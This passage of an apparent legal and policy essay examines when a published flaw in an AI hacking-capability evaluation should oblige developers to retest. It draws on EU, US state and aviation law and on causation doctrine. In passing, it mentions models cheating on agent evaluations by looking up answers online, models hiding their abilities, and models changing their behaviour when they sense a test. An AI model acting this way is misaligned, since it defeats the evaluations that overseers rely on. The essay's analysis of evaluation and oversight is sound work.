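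An official deadline can influence negligence cases outside its legal scope. A hospital suing a software company could cite an order's three-day deadline as evidence of what careful organisations do, and the company could reply that the order was never meant for it. Similarly, if an AI authority ordered only frontier developers to retest, someone suing a six-person company could cite that order against it.

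Governments can also extend such orders by contract. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules on vulnerabilities mandatory by the same December date. A government that buys AI services could refuse to buy from any developer that ignores a confirmed evaluation flaw. This wouldn't require a new statute, but it would only influence companies that want to sell to the government.

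### Reporting a flaw and repairing it

The European Union has started with a duty to report. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to business software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the timetable for vulnerabilities:

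- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a remedy is available.

None of these deadlines tells the manufacturer when to produce the remedy. A company could send the first two reports on time and still be working on the repair months later. The Act does have a duty to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, including through security updates, but that part doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. (The new product liability directive has no such duty.)

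For a flawed hacking test, a duty to report would require the developer to tell an authority that it had relied on single attempts and that its model might be more capable than the score suggested. Reporting this takes an afternoon, while a duty to repair would require the $300,000 rerun and perhaps new safeguards.

The two duties also tend to have different triggers. The European deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw, so a company that doesn't look for problems has less to report. CISA counts from the date it lists the flaw, so nobody has to prove what any agency knew. Reporting is still useful, because an authority can't decide which flaws deserve an order without knowing which developers have them. A sensible law would probably require quick reports from everyone and repairs by a date the authority sets.

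Publicity complicates both duties. If an authority announced that a certain test misses dangerous models, criminals would learn which models are worth trying. The European system lets authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, and an AI authority might need a similar power while developers add safeguards.

The Cyber Resilience Act itself will rarely help with AI evaluations. The vulnerabilities it covers let someone attack the product, whereas an evaluation flaw hides what the product could do to others. Its preamble also excludes most standalone cloud services, through which many people use AI models.

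### What AI law already requires

By December 2026 the EU, California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but only the EU's rules come close to requiring a retest when somebody publishes a flaw.

| | In force | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Does a newly published flaw oblige a developer to retest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not expressly, though relying on an outdated test may be a breach |
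| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | The Commission, through the Act | Yes, if the flaw seriously undermines the developer's case that the model is safe enough |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | Only if the developer's own published framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The same as in California |

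#### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A published flaw in a test isn't an incident, so the article doesn't require developers to report it.

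The duty depends mostly on the phrase "state of the art". If evaluation researchers accept that single attempts are misleading, a developer that runs a new single-attempt test the following month will struggle to argue that its method reflects the state of the art. It is less clear that the article requires the developer to retest a model it has already released. The preamble refers to assessing risks continuously over a model's life, which suggests that it does, but the article specifies no trigger or deadline.

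The Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must find another adequate way to show that it complies.

The Code's safety chapter requires testers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities, and match what realistic misusers could manage. A hacking test that gives the model one attempt and no tools would probably fail this standard even before anyone published a paper about the flaw.

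Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The chapter also requires the signatory to update the report and repeat the full risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. Examples include developments that materially undermine the validity of its evaluations or materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods. A paper showing that a standard hacking test is broken could count as either.

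So a published flaw can require signatories to reassess a model, but only in some cases. If a paper suggested that the imaginary model's true score could easily exceed 50, the developer would have to reassess. If the paper suggested a true score of 41, the developer could leave its report unchanged until the next regular update, which normally comes within six months for its most capable models.

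Two weaknesses remain. The developer initially decides whether a finding is serious enough, and the Code allows it a "reasonable" time to act after learning of the problem. This looks more like the English approach in *Baker* than like an airworthiness directive. But the Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model, and ultimately restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, so a developer that dismisses a well-supported paper is taking a risk. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

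#### California and New York

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

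SB 53 doesn't specify how a company must test, and it gives careful companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to retest whenever credible research undermines an evaluation, breaking that promise violates the Act and could cost up to $1 million. Without such a promise, a published flaw creates no duty under the Act until at least the next annual review, and even then the company may decide to change nothing.

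SB 53 provides one indirect route, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that read in March that such scores are unreliable, then published the score of 38 in June as evidence of safety, may not qualify for that exception. But it could fix the problem by disclosing the flaw, without running another test.

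New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a paper that raised the sensible estimate of the risk could have made a retest necessary before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version follows California's approach of published frameworks. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Because that office can make rules to carry out the Act, it might eventually become the kind of authority this view calls for, though its rules would have to stay within a statute about frameworks and disclosure.

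Congress could override both state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal in the House by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A Senate draft reported in September would also displace state AI laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a release would be a much stronger official trigger than anything in SB 53. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though a federal standard is possible.

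A president can't displace state statutes by executive order alone. A federal law that overrode them wouldn't necessarily end negligence claims, because Congress often leaves state tort law in place when it sets safety standards. Whether the hospital could still sue would depend on the federal law's wording.

### Official advice on testing

Two government bodies already do part of the job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models and publish advice on how to test them. They work with developers largely by agreement, and neither can order a developer to retest.

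Their advice addresses several of the flaws described earlier. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests, which covers choosing a test that fits the question, running it, and reporting the results with their uncertainty. CAISI has described models cheating on agent evaluations, such as by finding solutions to hacking challenges on the internet, and recommends reading the transcripts of test runs to catch this. The British institute published a protocol in 2025 for treating elicitation as a controlled experiment, so that testers can tell how much a change in tools or prompting raises the score.

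Such advice can gain legal force in other ways. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A court in a negligence case could also treat a CAISI document much as Denning treated the 1951 anaesthetics textbook, as something every competent practitioner would know. A developer that still allowed only a single attempt after both institutes had warned against it would have a weak defence.

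Both institutes publish general guidance, but neither runs a public catalogue of flaws in particular tests with deadlines attached. They could start one without new legislation, though developers would be free to ignore it. The Bitsight figures suggest that such a list would still have some effect. Private organisations had no obligation to meet CISA's deadlines, yet they met a third or more of them for some of the most urgent flaws, although many might have done so without a list.

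### Delay, capture and expertise

If the authority needed eight months to confirm the flaw in the hacking test, developers could rely on the flawed test for every model they released in the meantime. CISA's record shows that an agency can list a flaw within a day of getting the evidence, but CISA was giving orders to other parts of the government. An authority that orders private companies to spend money must usually give them notice and a chance to object, and they can take it to court.

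Separating the warning from the order to rebuild the test would reduce the harm done by a slow final decision. Within days, the authority could tell developers that a finding looks credible and that they should check their own models. The order could follow once the authority had replicated the result.

Capture is harder to fix, because a regulator that depends on an industry for information may come to see problems the way the industry does. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example. In October 2018 one of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it didn't require a change to the software. That December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet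 might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on an update. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. A congressional investigation later criticised the FAA for delegating too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees.

The 737 MAX case is awkward for this view because the FAA did find an unsafe condition, name the aircraft and set a deadline, but it chose a remedy that was too weak. An AI authority under pressure from developers could similarly confirm that a hacking test was misleading and then require only a note in the model's documentation.

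Having several authorities reduces the reliance on any one of them. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, and a developer that sells worldwide would have to satisfy the strictest regulator among the markets it wanted to stay in. A legislature could also let outside researchers petition the authority to list a flaw, and require it to publish its reasons if it refused. These safeguards would make a finding harder to suppress, though they wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

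Expertise may be the most practical problem. To check a paper on elicitation, the authority needs access to the models, a lot of computing power, and people who could earn far more at the companies they would be checking. The AI Act helps with access, since the Commission can demand it and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk, but a paper about a flawed test would matter only if the panel could connect it to a particular dangerous model.

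The most serious objection is that the authority may do nothing. Under the pure form of this view, developers have no duty until the authority issues a notice, so they would have an incentive to argue that a finding needs more study. An outdated official standard can protect companies for years, as the 1972 noise code did in *Baker*.

A weaker form of the view avoids most of this. An official notice could set the latest date on which the duty begins and leave injured people free to prove that a particular developer should have acted sooner. The developer that reran the test in March and saw its model score 61 couldn't then wait for an order in April. Developers would lose some of the certainty that makes an official trigger attractive to them, but they would keep the most important part, a clear date after which they have no excuse.

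Even a quick and independent authority would depend on others to find flaws. CISA gets most of its evidence of attacks from security companies, researchers and other partners. An AI authority would probably also rely on outside evaluators and developers' own staff, and it couldn't list a flaw that nobody was willing to report.

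## The view that the search for flaws needs legal protection first

Suppose the imaginary developer's staff notice the problem in February, a month before any paper appears. An engineer gives the model twenty attempts at each hacking task, and its score rises from 38 to 61. The company then has actual knowledge that its test is misleading. If it releases the model anyway and criminals use it against a hospital, the engineer's results will be the hospital's best evidence against the company. If she had never run the experiment, the company could have pleaded ignorance until at least March.

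On this view, lawmakers should protect the people who look for flaws, both inside and outside the companies, before they attach new duties to published flaws. The best arguments for this come from two American law professors, Wendy Wagner and Ketan Ramakrishnan, although both also propose other measures.

### Why a manufacturer might choose ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, wrote about chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses years after exposure. Her argument runs as follows:

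1. An injured person must prove that the product probably caused the illness. Every court requires at least some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of harm.
2. Usually only the manufacturer is in a position to do the research. A cancer study on rodents took three or four years and cost $1 million to $2 million, and by 1987 the US government had run such animal studies on only 308 substances.
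3. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance".
4. A manufacturer that does research may discover a danger and so create the evidence against itself. If it finds nothing, some courts will let it use the state-of-the-art defence, but plaintiffs can often choose a court that won't. Testing that falls slightly short of the standard earns no protection at all.

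Wagner separates scientific uncertainty that no practical experiment can resolve from uncertainty that remains only because nobody has paid for an ordinary test. As an example of the first kind, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Courts make the injured person bear both kinds of uncertainty, though the manufacturer could easily resolve the second. AI involves both kinds. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but a developer can find out fairly quickly whether giving a model twenty attempts raises its score.

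Her evidence is that more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research. A National Research Council study had found enough data for at least a partial safety assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which regulators require companies to test, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. These figures are good evidence that manufacturers test when required to, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits stops them from testing, since testing costs money and many would skip it anyway.

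Avoiding tests doesn't always protect a company in court, either. Merrell, which made the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, did only minimal safety studies, all after it had started selling the drug. In one case a Texas jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, despite weak evidence that the drug had caused the injury. Jurors said afterwards that they had spent more time on Merrell's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. The judge halved the punitive award, and the Texas Supreme Court threw out the whole verdict in 1997. Wagner thinks some juries and judges relax the rules on causation because they don't want to reward a company for failing to test.

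The argument fits AI only partly. Wagner limits it to delayed harms, but a hospital knows at once that its network is down. Outside researchers can buy access to a model and repeat a hacking test for far less than the price of a rodent study. But they can't test a model that the developer keeps for internal use, and they usually can't remove the safeguards from one that it sells. The hospital may have trouble proving that criminals used this model, or that a better test would have changed the release.

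Ignorance of a flaw protects a developer much less once the flaw is published, because the developer can then have constructive knowledge of it. Wagner's argument is therefore mainly about unpublished flaws.

### Immunity for good testing

Wagner would change the rules on causation so that a manufacturer's position improves as it tests more:

- If the manufacturer hasn't done a minimum of testing, the injured person must show exposure to the product and a serious harm that it might have caused. The court then presumes causation, and the manufacturer has to disprove it.
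- If it has done the minimum, the ordinary rules apply.
- If it has done state-of-the-art testing that shows a low risk, it is immune, even if later research proves the product harmful.

The manufacturer would have to publish its results, and the rules would take effect only after a grace period of five to ten years. Wagner wanted a national checklist, because a vague standard would lead to long arguments over how much testing is enough. Her suggested minimum was a single laboratory test on bacteria, which cost $2,000 to $4,000 and might miss more than half of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. State-of-the-art testing could cost up to 100,000 times as much.

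An AI developer that released a model without running any hacking test would have to prove that the model didn't contribute to a break-in. A developer that ran a basic test would face the ordinary rules, and one that ran the best available test and got a low score would be immune.

Wagner acknowledges that a company in the middle category could stop after a cheap test gave a worrying result, and its risk of liability would still be "essentially zero", because injured people could rarely prove causation. The immunity is a bigger problem for capability tests, which can become obsolete within months, while a test for chemicals may stay adequate for decades. If the best available hacking test in January allowed a single attempt, a developer that passed it would still be immune when a hospital was attacked in June, despite the March paper. An AI version would need to end the immunity when credible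 research undermines the test.

### Ramakrishnan on AI developers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on tort law and frontier AI, defends negligence as the main legal basis for AI liability. He argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover everything from a public release to a model that escapes during internal use, and that it takes account of a model's benefits to society.

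He also thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful.

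Ramakrishnan concludes that any form of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer can use its test records to show that it took care, but plaintiffs can use the same records to prove causation or to show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

Both sides rely on OpenAI's testing in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. His family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. So a developer that cuts back on testing to avoid creating evidence may instead let plaintiffs argue that it tested too little.

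Strict liability wouldn't remove the disincentive to search for flaws. Evidence of bad conduct could still increase the damages, and evidence of causation would be even more dangerous because a company couldn't defend itself by proving that it took care. Ramakrishnan is especially worried about this in AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover poorly understood risks. He adds that regulators in other dangerous industries demand tests, but AI has no such regulators. This is less true in Europe because of the AI Act.

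He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer harms someone and either didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or didn't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could also penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used. If one developer had a better hacking test, comparable developers would then risk a penalty for not using it. But he doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks and lets independent parties check that they do. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that heavy regulation might be premature, but he now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

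### Repairs after an accident

American courts already have a rule meant to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging repairs. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. They may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was. At least 42 states have evidence codes modelled on the federal rules.

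The protection would do little for the engineer who found the flaw in February. According to the drafters' notes in an earlier edition of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010), the rule doesn't cover changes made before the accident. If the company started using twenty attempts in April and the break-in happened in June, the hospital could tell the jury about the change. The developer would get more protection by fixing its test after the attack, but waiting would make the attack more likely and would itself look careless.

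The rule also covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. Goldberg Segalla (2021), a law firm, collects rulings that let plaintiffs use a company's own analysis of an accident. If the developer reran the test after the break-in, the hospital could probably use the new score of 61 but not the developer's decision to change its testing policy.

Courts also disagree about whether to exclude evidence of repairs that have nothing to do with the accident. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two product cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance* (2007), a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cooling device, holding that the company's reason for the change was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), which concerned a hernia implant, a trial judge required a connection between the repair and the injury. If a developer changed its test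 after the break-in, but only because it had read a new paper, it would be protected under the first approach and perhaps not under the second.

### Confidential self-criticism

Some courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let the developer withhold the finding itself. An influential early ruling, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the court thought doctors wouldn't criticise their colleagues candidly if the minutes could be used in a malpractice case. Most states now protect this kind of medical review by statute.

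Outside medicine, the privilege is much less secure. The usual test, which Snell & Wilmer (2014) set out, has four conditions:

- The information comes from a critical self-analysis by the party that wants protection.
- The public has a strong interest in keeping such information flowing.
- Disclosure in lawsuits would discourage people from producing it.
- The party expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it so.

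The engineer's February report might meet all four, but only if the company told nobody. Publishing the flaw, or warning competitors about it, would probably forfeit the privilege. The privilege therefore gives a company a reason to look for flaws but also a reason to keep them secret, which makes it poorly suited to a problem that several developers may have.

A claim of "self-evaluation" privilege would probably fail. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a man injured on a cruise ship wanted the minutes of the company's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit held that the privilege, if it existed, didn't cover routine safety reviews that a company carries out voluntarily. A capability test before each release looks a lot like such a review. The privilege may not work against regulators either. The Fifth Circuit recounted that the aluminium company Kaiser claimed it against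 subpoenas from the federal mine safety agency, and two judges refused to apply it to certain documents written before an accident.

Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a case where the privilege did succeed. American Airlines used it to withhold safety reports from former employees who were suing for age discrimination. The employees weren't claiming that unsafe flying had injured them, whereas a flawed test would be central to the hospital's case.

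A company could instead have its lawyers run the review. The Ninth Circuit (2025) held, over a dissent, that attorney-client privilege covered the meetings of a San Diego sheriff's internal review board. This privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the hospital could still ask what the model scored.

### Researchers outside the companies

An outside researcher who checks whether a model can break into networks has to ask it to do so, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue.

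Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules, and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, went further and called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way of passing reports to every company affected.

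A safe harbour of this kind has an advantage over the privileges, because it protects the researcher without hiding anything from an injured person. Its main limit is that a company can waive only its own claims, so the researcher could still be prosecuted, or sued by the owner of a network they damage. Researchers may also hold back for reasons that a promise not to sue doesn't remove. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation to get access to models. He was discussing expert witnesses, but the same pressures could discourage someone from publishing an embarrassing flaw.

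Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company an agreed time to respond before publishing. The company has actual knowledge of the flaw from the day someone there reads the report. If five developers use the flawed test and only one gets the report, the other four may keep relying on the test to release models. A system that notified all five would give them the same date of knowledge and greatly shorten any later dispute over who knew what.

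### Keeping the facts open

The main objection to protecting companies is that it hides evidence from the people they injure. The hospital might never learn that the developer had seen its model score 61 in February. Immunity could also reward testing done for appearances. Wagner describes research in which Merrell reported that Bendectin had no effect on animals, although those given higher doses seemed to suffer more harm. An AI developer could get a reassuring score more easily than Merrell did, by using weak prompts or leaving out tools. Wagner suggests detailed testing protocols, government certification of testers and criminal penalties for fraud. These would help, but somebody would have to enforce them.

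The usual reply is that courts can protect a company's analysis and leave the facts open. The trial judge in *Dowling* tried this before the appeal, withholding the committee's minutes but letting the injured man question witnesses about objective evidence. For the hacking test, the facts would include the scores, the dates, the number of attempts and the transcripts. The analysis would include the engineer's memo explaining why the old test failed and who should have noticed.

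This compromise works well when the company has run an experiment, but less well if its safety team only read the March paper and wrote a memo agreeing with it, because that memo may be the only proof of what the company knew. The hospital could still use the paper to show that the developer should have known, which is enough for negligence, but punitive damages would be much harder to win. That may be acceptable once the flaw is public. Before publication, the hospital would have no paper to use as evidence, so a company should have to report the flaw promptly if it wants to keep its analysis private. The present privilege does nearly the opposite, because it depends on confidentiality.

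### What happens to other developers' duties

Most of these protections leave other developers' duties intact. Rule 407, for example, doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a repair as evidence if the person who made it isn't being sued. The Southern District of New York (2024) cites five appeals court decisions on this point. In one of them, *Pau v. Yosemite Park & Curry Co* (1991), the National Park Service had put up warning signs after a fatal bicycle accident, and the court allowed evidence of the signs against the company that had rented out the bicycle. The park service wasn't a defendant, so using its signs as evidence wouldn't discourage it from putting them up. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), the Third Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude evidence of another company's redesign of a machine. If one developer starts using twenty attempts per task, the hospital could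 use that change as evidence against a competitor that still allows one.

A privilege for self-criticism wouldn't reduce other developers' duties, but it could delay them, because developers can't act on a finding that another company keeps private. Safe harbours for outside researchers would probably bring those duties forward, since researchers would publish more flaws for developers to act on.

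Immunity for good testing is the exception because it would protect every developer that had passed the flawed test, as would a conclusive safe harbour for following industry standards. A legislature could limit the damage by ending the immunity a fixed time after the flaw is published, perhaps three months, for any developer that hasn't checked whether the flaw affects its own model.

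## One flaw and three developers under each rule

A new invented case shows where the five views lead to different results. On day 0, a research group publishes a paper showing that a common hacking test gives models too few attempts. A typical model scores 12% on the old test and 31% on a corrected one. Retesting a model takes three weeks and costs $0.4 million. Three developers have been using the old test, and each has a written rule that any model scoring above 20% must have extra safeguards:

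- Developer A found the flaw six months before the paper appeared and told nobody.
- Developer B is a large company whose staff read evaluation research.
- Developer C is a small company that adapts an open model, meaning one that anyone can download and modify.

Each company releases one model on day 10 and another on day 120. Both times it relies on the old score and adds no extra safeguards.

The jump in the score is realistic. If a model had a 12% chance of solving any task on each attempt, three independent attempts would raise its score to about 32%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a real model would probably need more attempts to reach that score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version.

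### Which releases breach the duty

Nobody has settled when most of these duties would begin, so the comparison needs some assumptions:

- If publication binds everyone at once, the duty begins on day 0. A developer that can't retest in time must delay its release or add the safeguards.
- If developers get time to learn and act, a reasonable one needs 30 days to hear of the flaw and another 60 to respond, so the duty begins on day 90. C gets no extra time for being small. A's greater than average knowledge brings its own date forward to about four months before the paper.
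- If industry practice sets the duty, following custom is a complete defence, and most developers don't adopt the corrected test until about day 270.
- If a public authority sets the duty, it confirms the flaw on day 40 and forbids every developer, including C, to rely on old scores after day 100.
- If the law protects the search for flaws first, a developer that passed the best published test is immune until 90 days after a paper discredits that test. A developer that hid the flaw gets no immunity.

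The table shows which releases would breach the duty, leaving aside for now whether the retest is worth its cost.

| What sets the duty | A, day 10 | A, day 120 | B, day 10 | B, day 120 | C, day 10 | C, day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Time to learn and act | Breach | Breach | No | Breach | No | Breach |
| Industry practice | No | No | No | No | No | No |
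| Public authority | No | Breach | No | Breach | No | Breach |
| Protection for the search | Breach | Breach | No | Breach | No | Breach |

By day 120, all three developers are in breach under every rule except industry practice, but this result depends heavily on the assumed dates. If most developers had adopted the corrected test by day 100, all three would be in breach on day 120 under industry practice too. If the authority had needed eight months to confirm the flaw, none would be in breach under its rule.

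If the duty depends on custom or an official order, A avoids liability for its first release on day 10, even though it had known for six months that its test was misleading. That result is hard to defend and is a good reason to prefer the weaker forms of both views, in which custom is only evidence and an official notice sets only the latest date the duty can begin. Protection for the search could also let A avoid liability if lawmakers kept its internal findings out of court without requiring A to report them.

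B's first release is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because B may have been able to switch on existing safeguards by day 10 even though it couldn't have finished a retest.

### What the retest is worth

The Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, gives different answers for B and C. Suppose that retesting one of B's models would cut the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.5 percentage points. The retest is then worth

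0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million.

That is more than six times its cost, so B is negligent if it leaves the retest out. If the possible loss from C's model is $20 million, the same reduction is worth

0.005 × $20 million = $0.1 million.

The retest would cost C $0.4 million and prevent $0.1 million of expected loss, so C isn't negligent for skipping it. With the same reduction in risk, the retest would prevent more expected loss than it costs only if the possible loss were above $80 million.

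C is therefore not in breach on day 120 if its duty is to take reasonable care, but it is still in breach under an official order that makes no exception for small companies. In product liability, C might have to pay for a defective model even though skipping the retest was sensible.

Delay also costs money, which is partly why B should get some time. A retest started on day 0 would finish on day 21 and delay B's first release by 11 days. If that delay would cost B more than $2.1 million, the full burden exceeds $2.5 million, and B may release without the retest. B can retest the model due on day 120 while preparing the release, so the burden for that model is only $0.4 million.

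The $20 million figure for C is questionable. The formula counts what victims could lose, which depends little on C's size or how much it could pay. If C runs a scheduling tool for a few hospitals and knows who its users are, $20 million may be fair. If C posts its adapted model online for anyone to download, criminals might do as much damage with it as with B's. C could reply that criminals can already download the original model, so the retest would reduce the risk by much less than 0.5 points.

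Even when the full retest isn't worth the money, C may have a duty to run a cheaper test. Spending $20,000 on extra attempts at a few tasks is worthwhile if it gives at least a fifth of the full retest's benefit. The company that built the open model could also test it once for everybody. With five adapters in C's position, that test would be worth $0.5 million in total, although no single adapter should pay for it alone. Each adapter would still have to consider whether its own changes had made the model better at hacking.

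Every developer can owe reasonable care and still have to do quite different things. A should have acted on its own result months earlier, B should run the full retest, and C should do a cheap check. A statute requiring every developer to retest within 90 days would waste C's money. Requiring them to investigate credible findings and respond in proportion would fit all three better, but it would be harder to enforce.

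#### Who pays for C's model

If C's model does harm, the victim may prefer to sue the larger company that built the original model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that open models make it even harder to decide who should pay.

Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable, but can't believe that a court would make the original developer pay unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any responsible company. C and the original developer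 would presumably argue about whether C's changes were substantial. Training that greatly improved the model's hacking ability would probably count, while teaching it hospital vocabulary probably wouldn't.

### Whether the retest would have changed anything

Causation is the step most likely to defeat a claim. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with the model that B released on day 120, and the hospital proves that B was careless. The hospital must still show that the attack wouldn't have happened but for that carelessness. *Three Arguable Mistakes* (2009), a law review article on causation, describes this but-for test as dominant in American law. The injured party must show that the test is more likely than not met, unless a court shifts the burden of proof.

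Showing that the release led to the attack isn't enough, because B was careless only in skipping the retest. Ramakrishnan discusses this problem in reply to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who considers it a reason to prefer strict liability. Once the hospital has established that the criminals used B's model, it has to prove four more things:

1. The corrected test would have given the model a score above 20%.
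2. B would then have added the safeguards or held the model back.
3. The safeguards would have stopped these criminals.
4. The criminals wouldn't have managed the attack with another model or by themselves.

If these four are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 41%. Juries rarely multiply probabilities like this, but the arithmetic shows how a case can be weak overall even when every step looks strong.

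The paper's figure of 31% is only a typical score. If B's own model would have scored 14%, B would have released it with the same safeguards. Skipping the retest was still careless, since B couldn't have known the result beforehand, but the hospital loses because the retest wouldn't have changed the release. Courts reason the same way about missing warnings that would have made no difference. In a case reprinted in the casebook chapter *Negligence*, from CALI, a visitor called Garrison had an accident at a county transfer station that had no sign warning of the danger. The court found that the missing sign didn't cause the accident because Garrison already knew about the danger.

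#### Evidence for each step

The missing score may be easier to reconstruct than most lost evidence, because an expert can run the corrected test after the attack if B has kept a copy of the model. The expert should use only methods that were available on day 120, since later elicitation techniques might push the score above 20% when a retest at the time would not have. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends trying a test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the test detects it. It also warns that this check can overstate the test's power if the model under examination changes its behavior in response to signs of a test. B might then argue that even the corrected test would have missed the danger.

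B's written 20% rule could help to prove carelessness, as the law firm Hogan Lovells expects of internal AI policies generally. The rule is also the best evidence of what B would have done with a higher score, because a company with a firm rule can't easily claim that it would have ignored the rule. Unfortunately, a developer with no rule would be in a better position on this point.

The hospital will probably find it hardest to show that the safeguards would have worked and that the criminals had no good alternative. It may not know which model they used. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim whose bank login is stolen may never find out that AI was involved. If B runs the model on its own servers, its logs may identify the criminals' account, but if C lets people download its model, there may be no logs. Ramakrishnan observes that requiring proof of causation can therefore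 reward a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release.

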